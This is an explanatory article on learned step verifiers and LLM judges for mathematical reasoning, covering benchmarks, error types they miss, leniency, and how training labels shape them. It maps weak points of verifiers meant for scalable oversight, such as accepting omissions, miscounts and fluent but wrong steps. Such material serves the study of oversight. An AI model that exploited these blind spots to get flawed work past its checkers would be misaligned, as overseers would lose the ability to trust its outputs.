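# Which reasoning errors learned step verifiers miss, and whether human graders miss them too

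## What a step verifier does, and what counts as a missed error

A step verifier is a learned model that reads a language model's step-by-step solution to a problem and judges whether each step is correct. Developers use step verifiers to choose the best of many candidate solutions and to reward sound reasoning when they train other models. Some researchers also hope to use them for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided. These uses depend on the verifier catching errors, but verifiers miss a fair number of them. Almost all the research on which errors they miss concerns mathematics, so the findings may not carry over unchanged to other subjects.

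A step verifier takes a problem and a solution split into numbered steps. It outputs either a score for every step or the index of the first wrong step, with −1 meaning "no error". *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of such verifiers, gives an example that asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Step 0 of the solution correctly recalls that the cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. The first error is in step 2, so a good verifier outputs 2. That step uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign (the true identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ), and this leads the solution towards cos 28° when the right answer is 152.

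### Trained scorers and prompted judges

A process reward model (PRM) is a step verifier trained to score each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built an influential early one on GPT-4 in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens. After the last token of each step, their PRM predicts one extra token that stands for a verdict on the step. The step's score is the probability of a favourable verdict. The PRM scores every step in one pass over the solution, so the method takes little compute. People labelled the training steps by hand, while other developers estimate the labels from final answers.

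An LLM judge, which some papers call a critic model, is a general language model prompted to find errors in a solution or to grade it. It needs no special training, and it usually writes out a check of each step before naming the first wrong one. Zheng and colleagues thought the best judges beat the PRMs of 2024 because judges can reason before giving a verdict.

PRMs and judges now differ less than they did, because newer "generative" PRMs also write an analysis before they give a score. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains models that comment on each step under four fixed headings, such as consistency with earlier steps, and then end with "correct" or "incorrect". The main remaining difference is that developers train a PRM for this task but only instruct a judge to do it.

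The usual way to turn scores into verdicts is to set a threshold and count the first step that scores below it as the first error. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct steps. When Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave a negative label more than a 20% probability, because the PRM tended to favour positive labels.

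### How one bad score disappears in a solution score

To rank whole solutions, a PRM's user needs one number per solution. Lightman and colleagues took the probability that every step is correct, which they computed as the product of the step scores:

solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a three-step solution gets the scores 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, but the second step is wrong. The product of the scores is about 0.90, so the whole solution looks sound. Had the verifier scored the wrong step at 0.10, the product would have been about 0.10 and the solution would have ranked low. The other two scores can't be relied on to lower the product, because those steps may be correct.

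A missed error can also cause a flawed solution to outrank a correct one. Suppose a ten-step solution has no errors and every step scores 0.98. The product of its scores is about 0.82, so the flawed three-step solution wins. Lightman and colleagues noted this bias against long solutions and considered it slight. Using the lowest step score instead of the product would put the ten-step solution ahead, 0.98 to 0.95, but the flawed solution would still score high. In their experiment, the PRM picked the best of 1,860 candidate solutions to each problem. The product led to a correct final answer on 78.2% of problems and the minimum on 77.6%, so the choice made little difference. Both methods remain in use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), for instance, applies the product to PRMs trained as correct-or-incorrect classifiers and the minimum to PRMs with real-valued scores.

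### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance, or missed error, is a wrong step or proof that the verifier judges correct. A false rejection is a correct step or proof that it judges wrong. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the judge. In the first, a solution about a stock of bandages simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The judge repeated the faulty line without redoing the sum and accepted it. In the second, the solution correctly multiplied the sides of a rectangle, 4 yards by 5, but the judge rejected the step over a quibble about which side the diagram labeled as the length.

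When the task is to name the first incorrect step, a verifier can fail in a third way, by naming a different step. Zhou and colleagues treat this separately from false acceptance, though the two can overlap. If the verifier names a step after the real error, it has accepted that error. If it names an earlier, sound step, we can't tell whether it would have caught the real error.

Zhang and colleagues report that a PRM that could not see the later steps located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, pointed to the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error outright in 13.2%. A reader who saw only the 49.2% accuracy and counted the other 50.8% as missed errors could overstate the misses nearly fourfold.

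Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate missed errors from false alarms on earlier steps in *LSR-Ben*, a test built from science and logic problems. They count flagging a step after the first error as a miss. On average, the four best PRMs missed the first error in 52.7% of flawed solutions, and the four best LLM judges missed it in 26.6%. The judges were slightly more likely to flag a correct step before the first error (28.6% against 22.7%).

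Most papers call a false acceptance a "false positive", but the same literature also uses the phrase for a solution that reaches the right final answer by flawed reasoning. Lightman and colleagues use both meanings in one paper. Their main text uses the second, while an appendix uses the phrase for errors that their PRM accepted, such as a count that was too small by a factor of two. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses only the second meaning. So does *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), which reports such false positives in 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini, on questions chosen to provoke them. These counts describe the models' solutions and don't show whether a step verifier would have accepted them.

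Sun and colleagues use "false positive" for a flag that the verifier raises too early and "false negative" for a missed error, which reverses the more common usage.

The two main meanings are connected, because a program that checks only the final answer is a crude verifier that wrongly accepts solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to grade-school problems in their sample, and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set. On hard problems, then, a correct final answer is weak evidence that the steps are correct, which is much of the reason for wanting step verifiers.

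### Miss rate and share of misses

Papers on this subject report two quantities that are easy to confuse. The miss rate for a type of error is the fraction of errors of that type that the verifier accepts. A type's share of misses is the fraction of accepted errors that belong to that type.

An error type's share of all misses can differ greatly from the rate at which a verifier misses that type. Suppose, as an invented example, that a set of solutions contains 100 counting errors and 1,000 algebra slips, and a verifier misses 40 of the counting errors and 100 of the algebra slips. It misses 40% of counting errors and 10% of algebra slips, so its miss rate is four times as high for counting errors. But algebra slips make up 100 of the 140 misses, or 71%, because there are so many more of them, and a pie chart of the misses would make algebra look like the verifier's weak point.

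Algebra's share of the misses can also change when the verifier does not. If the models that write the solutions improve and make only 500 algebra slips, the same verifier will miss about 50 of them. Algebra's share of the misses then falls from 71% to 56%, while the verifier's miss rate on algebra slips stays at 10%. Shares are useful for knowing which undetected errors will turn up most often in practice. But a claim that verifiers are blind to some kind of error is about miss rates, and computing those requires counting the errors the verifier caught as well as the ones it missed.

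### The standard test, and where scores stand

ProcessBench set the usual format for testing step verifiers. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote for problems from four existing collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (problems up to olympiad level). The errors are natural, meaning the models made them while trying to solve the problems, rather than planted, meaning a researcher wrote them into correct solutions.

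Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators, out of at most five, had to agree on each label. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators could not reach this agreement. Discarding these solutions makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the errors that experts find hardest to judge, which are the ones someone worried about oversight would most want to know about.

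Only the first error counts, because the steps after it are hard to label as correct or incorrect. For example, if step k finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the next step may apply valid algebra to the wrong value.

The score combines the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must name the exact step, with its accuracy on clean ones, where it must output −1. The two go into a harmonic mean, which the field calls F1:

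F1 = 2 × A_flawed × A_clean / (A_flawed + A_clean)

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on clean solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero. In the original tests on Omni-MATH, Llama-3.3-70B was right on 90.5% of clean solutions and 28.2% of flawed ones, which gives an F1 of 43, compared with a plain average of 59.

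In 2024 the best PRM in Zheng and colleagues' comparison scored 56.5 averaged over the four collections, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini 87.9. Those figures are now history. Papers from 2026 give the following, with "thinking" meaning that the model reasons at length before it answers:

| Verifier | Kind | ProcessBench F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash, thinking | LLM judge | 84.4 | Sun and colleagues |
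| DeepSeek-v3.2, thinking | LLM judge | 81.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | LLM judge | 80.1 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPRM-14B | PRM | 75.8 | Zhang and colleagues |

PRMs have improved a lot since 2024. The trend for judges is less clear, since o1-mini's old score is higher than any in the table. That doesn't show that judges got worse, because set-ups differ between papers and affect the scores. GPT-5.5 falls to 72.7 without its thinking mode, and Qwen3-8B without thinking scores 59.3 in Sun and colleagues' tests but 65.9 in Zhou and colleagues'. Gaps of a few points between papers mean very little.

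A newer model does better still under easier conditions. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from the two easier collections. The model located the first error exactly in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and accepted 97 of 100 error-free ones. But it was given the reference solution and the final answer, which the usual test withholds.

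Scores near 80 are also partly due to the age of the test, whose solutions came from models that are weak by current standards. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had verifiers check answers, most of them proofs, that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. They counted a step without enough justification as wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 at finding the first error, down from 78.3 on the older test. GPT-5, the best of the 29 verifiers, scored 69.7. Nearly all the weak verifiers failed by marking almost every step correct. Scores are also lower outside mathematics. On the science and logic problems of Sun and colleagues, the same PRM averages 37.4 and Gemini-3.8-flash 64.4.

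None of these scores show which kinds of errors verifiers miss. ProcessBench counts bad algebra, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors, but its annotators did not record the type of each error because Zheng and colleagues judged that sorting them was not feasible. The benchmark therefore cannot settle the first question people disagree about here, which is whether verifiers miss some kinds of error more than others. Verifiers may be systematically poor at noticing a missing case, for example, or they may have learned to be lenient from faulty labels and miss any error that is hard to detect.

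The second dispute is over whether human graders miss the same errors as step verifiers. A human reviewer who accepts the same wrong steps as the verifier adds little protection, even if each seems reliable when assessed alone.

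## The view that verifiers miss particular kinds of error

One possible explanation for missed errors is that verifiers are good at noticing steps that break a familiar rule, such as a false algebraic identity, but poor at noticing errors that can be found only by recounting, listing the cases or checking an earlier line. If this is right, a threshold strict enough to catch the hardest errors to detect would also reject many correct steps, because both receive similar scores.

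The clearest illustrations of this view come from Lightman and colleagues, who published four wrong solutions that their PRM accepted, each with a short comment on the mistake. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions to problems from the MATH dataset.

### Four errors that an early PRM accepted

In one problem, Bob and Alice each have a bag that holds one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to hers. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Alice chooses from 5 balls and Bob then chooses from 6, so there are 5 × 6 = 30 equally likely sequences. GPT-4 got this far correctly. It then wrote that the two must exchange balls of the same colour and that, because there are five colours, five sequences are favourable, which gives 5/30 = 1/6.

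But suppose Alice gives Bob a red ball. Bob now has two red balls, and returning either one makes the bags match. Each of Alice's 5 choices therefore allows 2 good choices for Bob, so there are 10 favourable sequences, not 5, and the probability is 10/30 = 1/3. The problem comes from a 2006 American school competition, and Po-Shen Loh's *2006 AMC 10B Problem 17* uses the same fact in its solution, that two of the six balls in Bob's bag qualify.

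Another accepted solution concerns two dog walkers, Denali with 16 dogs and Nate with 12. The problem comes down to finding a nonzero x for which

(16 + 4x) / 12 = (16 + x) / (12 − x)

GPT-4 correctly cross-multiplied, expanded the brackets and cancelled 192 from both sides to reach −16x + 48x − 4x² = 12x. The linear terms on the left add up to 32x, so subtracting 12x from both sides should give −4x² + 20x = 0, which leads to x = 5. GPT-4 subtracted 12x from the left side only and wrote −4x² + 20x = 12x. It then subtracted 12x again, from both sides, and got x = 2. Substitution into the original equation shows the mistake, since x = 5 makes both ratios equal to 3 while x = 2 makes them 2 and 1.8.

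In a third solution, GPT-4 had to find how many digits repeat in the decimal for 31/11111. Long division produces the digits 0, 0, 2, 7 and 9 and then returns to the starting remainder of 31, so the same five digits repeat, giving 0.0027900279… GPT-4 did the division correctly and noticed that the remainder was back to 31. But it marked only 279 as the repeating part and left out the two leading zeros, which makes the repeating block three digits long instead of five.

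Dropping the leading zero of a repeating block can also change the value a lot. In an invented example, someone writes the decimal for 1/27, which is 0.037037…, with 37 as the repeating block instead of 037. The result is 0.3737…, or 37/99, which is about ten times too large.

In the last accepted error, GPT-4 wrote that a sequence repeats every 12 terms when it repeats every 10. People usually want a sequence's period so they can find a distant term, which they do by dividing the term's position by the period and keeping the remainder. Suppose the letters A to J repeat in order and the question asks for the 100th letter. Since 100 is a multiple of 10, the answer is J, but a period of 12 leaves a remainder of 4 and gives D. For the 65th letter, both periods leave a remainder of 5 and give E, so checking the final answer would not reveal the error. GPT-4's count was off by two, so this is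 not the familiar off-by-one error.

All four steps read well. "There are five colours, so there are five ways" would be a good sentence in many similar problems. To find the mistake, a checker has to produce something that is not on the page, such as a list of Bob's choices, the terms of the sequence, or the line of algebra that should have come next. Three of the four mistakes are also omissions. One step leaves out five favourable sequences, another leaves out a subtraction on the right-hand side, and another leaves out two zeros. The fourth mistake, the wrong period, is a miscount.

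### The errors that the same PRM caught

Lightman and colleagues also printed four wrong solutions that their PRM caught. In one, GPT-4 correctly factored x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 into (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ − 1). It then treated x⁴ + 4 as a difference of squares and split it into (x² + 2)(x² − 2), which multiplies to x⁴ − 4. In a problem about remainders, GPT-4 rewrote t(t − 21) as t(1 − 21). In a problem about prime divisors, it divided 91 by 3 and got 31.

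These errors fit the view fairly well. The false difference of squares breaks a standard algebra rule, and a reader can see the mistake without working through the rest of the solution. A reader can catch the bad division with one small calculation.

The remaining example doesn't fit this view as well. GPT-4 was averaging test scores and turned 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 into 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100. To catch this error or the dog-walking one, a checker must compare the new expression with the one before it, yet the PRM caught this error and accepted the other. Perhaps it did so because 20 + 1 looks odd wherever it appears, whereas 20x and 12x both belong somewhere in the correct working of the dog problem. But it's easy to invent an explanation like that after seeing the verdicts, which is a reason to be wary of sorting errors by kind from a few examples.

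Problem difficulty does not separate the two groups either, which slightly favours the view. GPT-4 reached the right answer in 9.1% to 18.5% of its attempts at the problems with accepted errors. It did so in 4.5%, 5.8%, 48.0% and 93.5% of its attempts at the problems with caught errors, so two of those problems were harder than any in the accepted group. However, a solution to a hard problem can still contain a mistake that is easy to spot.

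The larger limitation is that the researchers chose these eight examples. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work, likewise showcased ten problems, with commentary on the PRM's strengths and weaknesses. Neither set can be used to calculate a miss rate. The only hint about frequency is a remark by Lightman and colleagues that counting mistakes like the wrong period "occasionally" fool the PRM, which suggests that it caught most of them. Measuring detection rates by error type requires a larger number of planted errors. The examples do suggest that verifiers may check whether a step fits its surroundings without redoing the work behind it.

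### Models that know the sum and don't use it

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, tested that guess on very simple word problems, written from eight templates, about adding two one-digit numbers. A typical solution says that 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. The researchers made flawed versions by changing the sum, the final answer or both to a wrong number, such as 16. The model must then complete a sentence about whether the solution is valid.

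The four models tested were small general models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each flawed solution was paired with an error-free one, and a model got credit only if it judged both correctly.

| Model | Only the sum is wrong | Sum and answer are wrong and match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini-3.8B | 89.5% | 41.0% |

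All four models gave the right sum every time when they had to complete the equation themselves. But when a solution said that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane has 16 apples, they mostly failed to catch the error. The Qwen model specialised for mathematics was nearly perfect when the sum in the equation differed from the final answer, but the worst of the four when they matched. It seems to have checked little besides whether the two numbers matched.

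Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produced the verdict. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these models. Each layer contains attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier in the text. The researchers found heads in the lower and middle layers that respond to whether the digits of the sum match those of the final answer, and named them "consistency heads".

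To test whether these heads matter, they recorded the attention patterns of six of the heads while Qwen-2.5-1.5B read a solution whose numbers disagreed. They then scaled the patterns up about threefold and inserted them while the model read a solution whose wrong numbers agreed. The model became much better at rejecting the error, and the other three models responded similarly.

The models can compute the correct sum but don't use it in the check, apparently because they compute it too late. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the correct sum from a model's internal state at each layer. In most of the models, the classifiers worked well only in the upper layers, after the middle layers had already compared the digits.

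When the researchers added the internal state from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back in at layer 1, the model's accuracy on matching errors rose by around 81% (evidently percentage points). A similar transfer also significantly improved two of the other models, but not Llama-3.2-3B. Phi-3-Mini was the only model whose middle layers already held much information about the correct sum. It was also the best at catching matching errors, as this explanation would predict, though one model is weak evidence.

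This is good evidence that a model can have the right number available and still approve the wrong one. It is uncertain how far this applies to step verifiers, because Bertolazzi and colleagues tested no PRMs and used only trivial sums. Older PRMs closely resemble the tested models in one respect, since they also give their verdict in a single token and cannot write out a calculation first.

Unlike a PRM that scores each step as it ends, the models in the experiment judged a solution after seeing both numbers. Such a PRM would see the wrong sum before anything had repeated it, so no matching number could mislead it. In the ball problem, for example, the PRM had to judge the count of five before the solution used it. The late arrival of the correct sum could still be a problem there.

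The gap should be easier to close for an LLM judge that writes out its checks, because it can do the sum in writing and then compare. But the judge has to redo the sum. The judge that accepted x + 44 in the bandage problem wrote a check that only copied the faulty line.

Later work makes the repair look harder than the layer-22 result suggests. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) examined models as they wrote their own step-by-step reasoning. Across several model families and sizes, the models' internal states contained early signals that predicted errors but did not show in the text. Four different interventions failed to use those signals to improve the reasoning. The paper concludes that the signals are useful for diagnosis but do not drive what the model does, and suggests that models would need training to act on them.

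An outside observer may be able to use such traces even if the model doesn't. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports that it is feasible to detect reasoning errors from the structure of the computation that produced each step. Both papers concern the model that writes the solution, but a step verifier usually reads a solution it didn't write and has no access to the computation behind it.

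### Finding the right earlier line

A checker can spot the dog-walking error by comparing it with the line just before it. To catch the decimal error, the checker has to see that the repeating block includes two zeros, which means going back to the start of the long division, where the number 31 first appears. A long solution contains many lines that are irrelevant to the step being checked, and these might distract a verifier.

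In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) tried removing the distraction of irrelevant earlier steps. They asked a language model which earlier steps each step depends on, then had it check the step's logic against only those premises and its calculations in isolation. They tested this on solutions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote to four collections of mathematics problems. Error identification improved by 6 to 16 percentage points over a judge that saw all the earlier steps.

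That is what one would expect if judges have trouble finding the relevant line, but some of the improvement may come from tracking how steps depend on each other rather than from closer reading. Mukherjee and colleagues also wanted to identify steps that are valid in themselves but rest on an earlier mistake. Their method finds these by following the links between steps, whereas the ordinary judge had to recognise them unaided. The judges were prompted models, so the result does not establish that trained PRMs have the same difficulty.

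### Noticing what is missing

A language model may have a more basic problem with omissions, since missing text gives it nothing to read. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The 4,302 test items were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. A few lines of ordinary code could solve the task.

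The models did surprisingly badly at listing what was missing. Fu and colleagues measured F1, which here combines the share of the missing material that a model listed with the share of its list that was really missing. Gemini-2.5-flash in thinking mode had the best average, 71.2, with 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems but only 30.9 on code changes. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, averaged 14.7.

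When the researchers inserted extra lines instead of removing them, three of the models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. They attribute the difference to attention, the mechanism by which a language model looks up earlier text, because a deleted line leaves no position for attention to point to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each deletion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and the two other models they tried gained 17 and 22 points.

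Both comparisons have weaknesses as evidence about attention. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, so a model could spot them in a poem or code by their style, without comparing the two documents. The markers showed where every gap was, which would help a human reader too. The best models scored above 95 on number sequences, so the architecture doesn't prevent them from detecting an absence.

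*AbsenceBench* also differs from checking a proof. Fu and colleagues note that it covers only deleted text, not omitted reasoning steps. Someone checking a proof has no complete original to compare it with and must work out what should be there.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions without seeing the full list. The researchers had added two wrong entries to some lists and deleted two correct ones from others. Qwen2.5-7B caught 70.6% of the wrong entries but restored only 10.0% of the deleted ones. The 14B model caught 86.0% and restored 14.8%.

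The largest model tested, with 72 billion parameters, restored 37.5% of the deletions, but it also proposed about five unneeded additions to each list that was already complete. Some of its improvement on omissions therefore came from proposing more additions in general. Omissions are also harder to catch in this comparison, because recognising a bad entry is easier than thinking of a missing one. But a verifier has the same difficulty when a proof leaves out a case.

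Clinical notes provide another example. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied judges that look for errors in notes written by AI. A judge can cite the phrase that contains an invented symptom or a wrong dose, but it has no phrase to cite when a symptom is omitted. The "missing line" marker doesn't help, because the judge has to find the omission before it can place the marker. When the researchers used an automatic search to rewrite the judge's instructions, the best version had the judge list what the note should contain and then check each item. A mathematician who suspects a missing case does much the same. The remedy for omissions is therefore similar to the remedy for miscounts, since both require the checker to make its own list before comparing it with the page.

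Newer models still have trouble noticing that something is missing, at least in pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine current models on 452 images from which an essential part had been removed. The models reported the part as not visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of cases, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did best. Human annotators were right 97.6% of the time. Models that describe the missing part may do so because they expect it to be there. A verifier could make the same mistake with a missing routine step in a proof, but an image test can't show that it does.

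None of these experiments tested a step verifier on mathematics, but there is reason to expect PRMs to have particular trouble with some omissions. A PRM scores only the steps that are present. If a proof by cases leaves out negative numbers, there is no step about them to score low. The PRM would have to mark down a later step, such as the one concluding the proof, even though that step may look just like the last line of a correct proof. The ball problem was easier in this respect because the undercount had its own step, yet the PRM still accepted it.

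### Evidence from inside trained verifiers

Two studies bear more directly on models trained to score reasoning. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, altered the input to such models and measured how the scores changed. Removing the problem statement had little effect, while changing numbers in the solution or disrupting the flow of its reasoning had a large effect. The scores therefore seem to depend mostly on whether a solution is internally consistent.

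That would explain the ball problem rather well. The wrong count is consistent with the rest of the solution, so the error shows only when the count is checked against the situation described in the question. The sensitivity to changed numbers also fits, because a number changed in one place will usually conflict with numbers elsewhere. However, Xu and colleagues studied reward models in general, including ones that score only whole solutions, and they did not sort errors by type.

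Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, examined the internals of a step verifier, a 28-layer version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They had seven language models generate five candidates for each next step and used the verifier to select among them. This improved the accuracy of ordinary mathematical models by up to about 75% in relative terms. It did not help reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before answering, and sometimes reduced their accuracy, by up to 14%.

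To find out why, the researchers tried to predict the PRM's scores from its internal state at each layer. For solutions by ordinary models, this was nearly impossible in the early layers and worked well only in the second half of the network. For solutions by reasoning models, it worked fairly well from the second layer on, which suggests that the PRM was reacting to superficial features of those solutions.

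They then broke the activity of a middle layer into 32,768 features and picked out 50 that responded more strongly to text from reasoning models. Ten responded to mathematical content or the way people discuss it, and the other 40 responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters.

The 80% figure describes the 50 selected features and does not mean that 80% of the PRM's judgment is about formatting. The researchers chose those features because they distinguish one style of writing from another, so a large share of stylistic features is unsurprising. They did not switch the features off to see whether the scores changed. For ordinary solutions, which this PRM handles well, the scores formed only after many layers of processing. The study does provide evidence from a real PRM that unfamiliar presentation can go with unreliable scores, but it does not test whether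 a miscount is harder for the PRM to detect than a false identity.

Verifiers might also approve whatever reads well for a reason unrelated to recounting or omission. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that PRMs give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps, which they attribute to severely imbalanced labels in the training data. A PRM with that bias would also have accepted the wrong ball count.

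## The view that misses come from leniency, training labels and difficulty

The rival explanation is that the kind of error matters little. A verifier may miss errors because it accepts too much in general, because its training labels marked wrong steps as right, or because it can't solve the problem it is checking. These causes need different fixes. A developer can make a lenient verifier stricter by changing its threshold or prompt, but that won't make it better at mathematics.

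### Making a verifier stricter

Zhou and colleagues use "strictness" for a verifier's overall tendency to accept or reject steps. They call it an under-critical mistake when a verifier finds no error in a flawed solution, and an over-critical mistake when it rejects an entirely correct one. When Qwen3-8B made either kind of mistake, its written check often read like an after-the-fact justification, so the researchers guessed that the model fixes its verdict before it writes the check.

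An LLM judge usually writes one paragraph about each step, with a blank line between paragraphs. The researchers recorded the model's internal state at the blank line just before the paragraph about the wrong step. They had the model check each flawed solution 16 times and kept only the solutions where at least one check named the right step and at least one found no error. From these they computed

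strictness direction = average state before a catch − average state before a miss

Adding a multiple of this direction to the judge's internal state at every blank line should make the judge stricter. The researchers built a second direction from error-free solutions to make the judge more lenient.

On the competition problems in ProcessBench, the strictness direction removed up to 33.3% of the under-critical mistakes, and the leniency direction removed up to 56.5% of the over-critical ones. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of the model's 36. Nobody had retrained the model, so it must already have been able to catch many of the errors it was missing.

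The stricter judge differed in its working as well as its verdict. In the bandage problem, it calculated that −16 + 100 is 84 and corrected x + 44 to x + 59, whereas the ordinary judge had copied the faulty line. This makes the two views harder to separate. If a lenient judge skips the recalculation, its leniency will look like a weakness in detecting the errors that only recalculation can reveal.

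Two-thirds of the under-critical mistakes remained even at the best setting, and making the judge stricter led it to reject more correct solutions. To reduce this trade-off, Zhou and colleagues added a small classifier that estimates whether a solution is correct, and they used the estimate to steer the judge. This raised Qwen3-8B's F1 on ProcessBench from 69.9 to 72.3. On the much harder proofs in Hard2Verify, the same model in thinking mode found the first error in 18.0% of flawed solutions without steering and 21.5% with it. Leniency can't be the main problem on those proofs unless steering corrected only a small part of it.

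The researchers also compared the ordinary prompt with one that told the judge to recalculate and to be "as critical as possible". Averaged over the four ProcessBench collections, their results were:

| Judge and prompt | First error found | Error-free solution accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | 12.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, critical | 16.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 55.2% | 82.2% |
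| Qwen3-8B, critical | 60.6% | 83.2% |

The larger model found more errors and accepted slightly more of the correct solutions, so the prompt improved the model's checking, whether or not it also changed how strict the model was. The smaller model gained four points on flawed solutions but lost 25 on correct ones, because being stricter helps little when a verifier can barely tell good steps from bad.

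### Failing to notice an error and excusing it

A judge may pass a flawed proof because it missed the flaw, or because it detected the flaw but treated it as minor. Fixing the first problem requires closer checking, and fixing the second requires a firmer rule about how heavily to penalize a flaw.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how generously judges grade university-level proofs. Five AI models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training graded them from 0 to 1. Seven LLM judges graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allowed small faults of presentation but not a serious gap.

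The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable judge, still passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts failed.

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts' rate, but it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed. Out of 100 proofs, that means about 13 false acceptances and 8 false rejections, which largely cancel out in the overall rate. A verifier's pass rate can therefore be close to the experts' even when the verifier accepts many flawed proofs.

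Gonzalez and colleagues report that model judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure where human graders deducted marks for missing assumptions or broken logic. The human graders routinely took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a proof simply assumed that a graph was finite. Giving such a proof credit looks like leniency, though the score alone can't show whether the judge noticed the flaw. The researchers had the impression that Llama 4 Maverick often failed to tell a subtle gap from sound reasoning, which would mean it missed such flaws rather than excused them.

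In one of their checks, the judges had to choose between pass and fail instead of using a graded scale, and they remained just as inclined to leniency. A judge that recognised a fatal flaw and was merely generous with partial marks should have failed the proof once partial marks were gone. This suggests that much of the leniency came from not seeing the flaw or not recognising how serious it was.

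A stricter marking scheme didn't help much either. When GPT-5.2 Pro graded with a version that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof, the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had graded by the more permissive scheme, though, so this is weak evidence about whether a judge can follow instructions to be strict.

Leniency also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and DeepSeek-V3 scored them about 0.20 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts, apparently because it penalized them for omitting routine steps that the experts didn't need written out. Making DeepSeek-V3 stricter in every field would therefore correct its scores in combinatorics but make them worse in complex analysis, which is evidence against a simple leniency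 explanation. The high scores in combinatorics could come from the field's heavy use of counting and case analysis, or from its difficulty, since several of the models were also much worse at solving combinatorics problems than problems in other fields.

### How Monte Carlo labels reward a good ending

Some of a PRM's leniency may come from its training data. Having people label every step is expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo labelling, which estimates the quality of a step by random sampling. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied it to about 500,000 problems with known answers.

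They had language models write six to eight solutions to each problem and split the solutions into steps. To label a step, they gave a model the problem and the solution through that step, had it finish the solution eight times, and compared the eight final answers with the known one. Under "hard" labelling, the step counts as correct if at least one of the eight answers is right. Under "soft" labelling, its label is the fraction that are right, so three right answers give 3/8. They discarded all steps after the first one labelled "incorrect".

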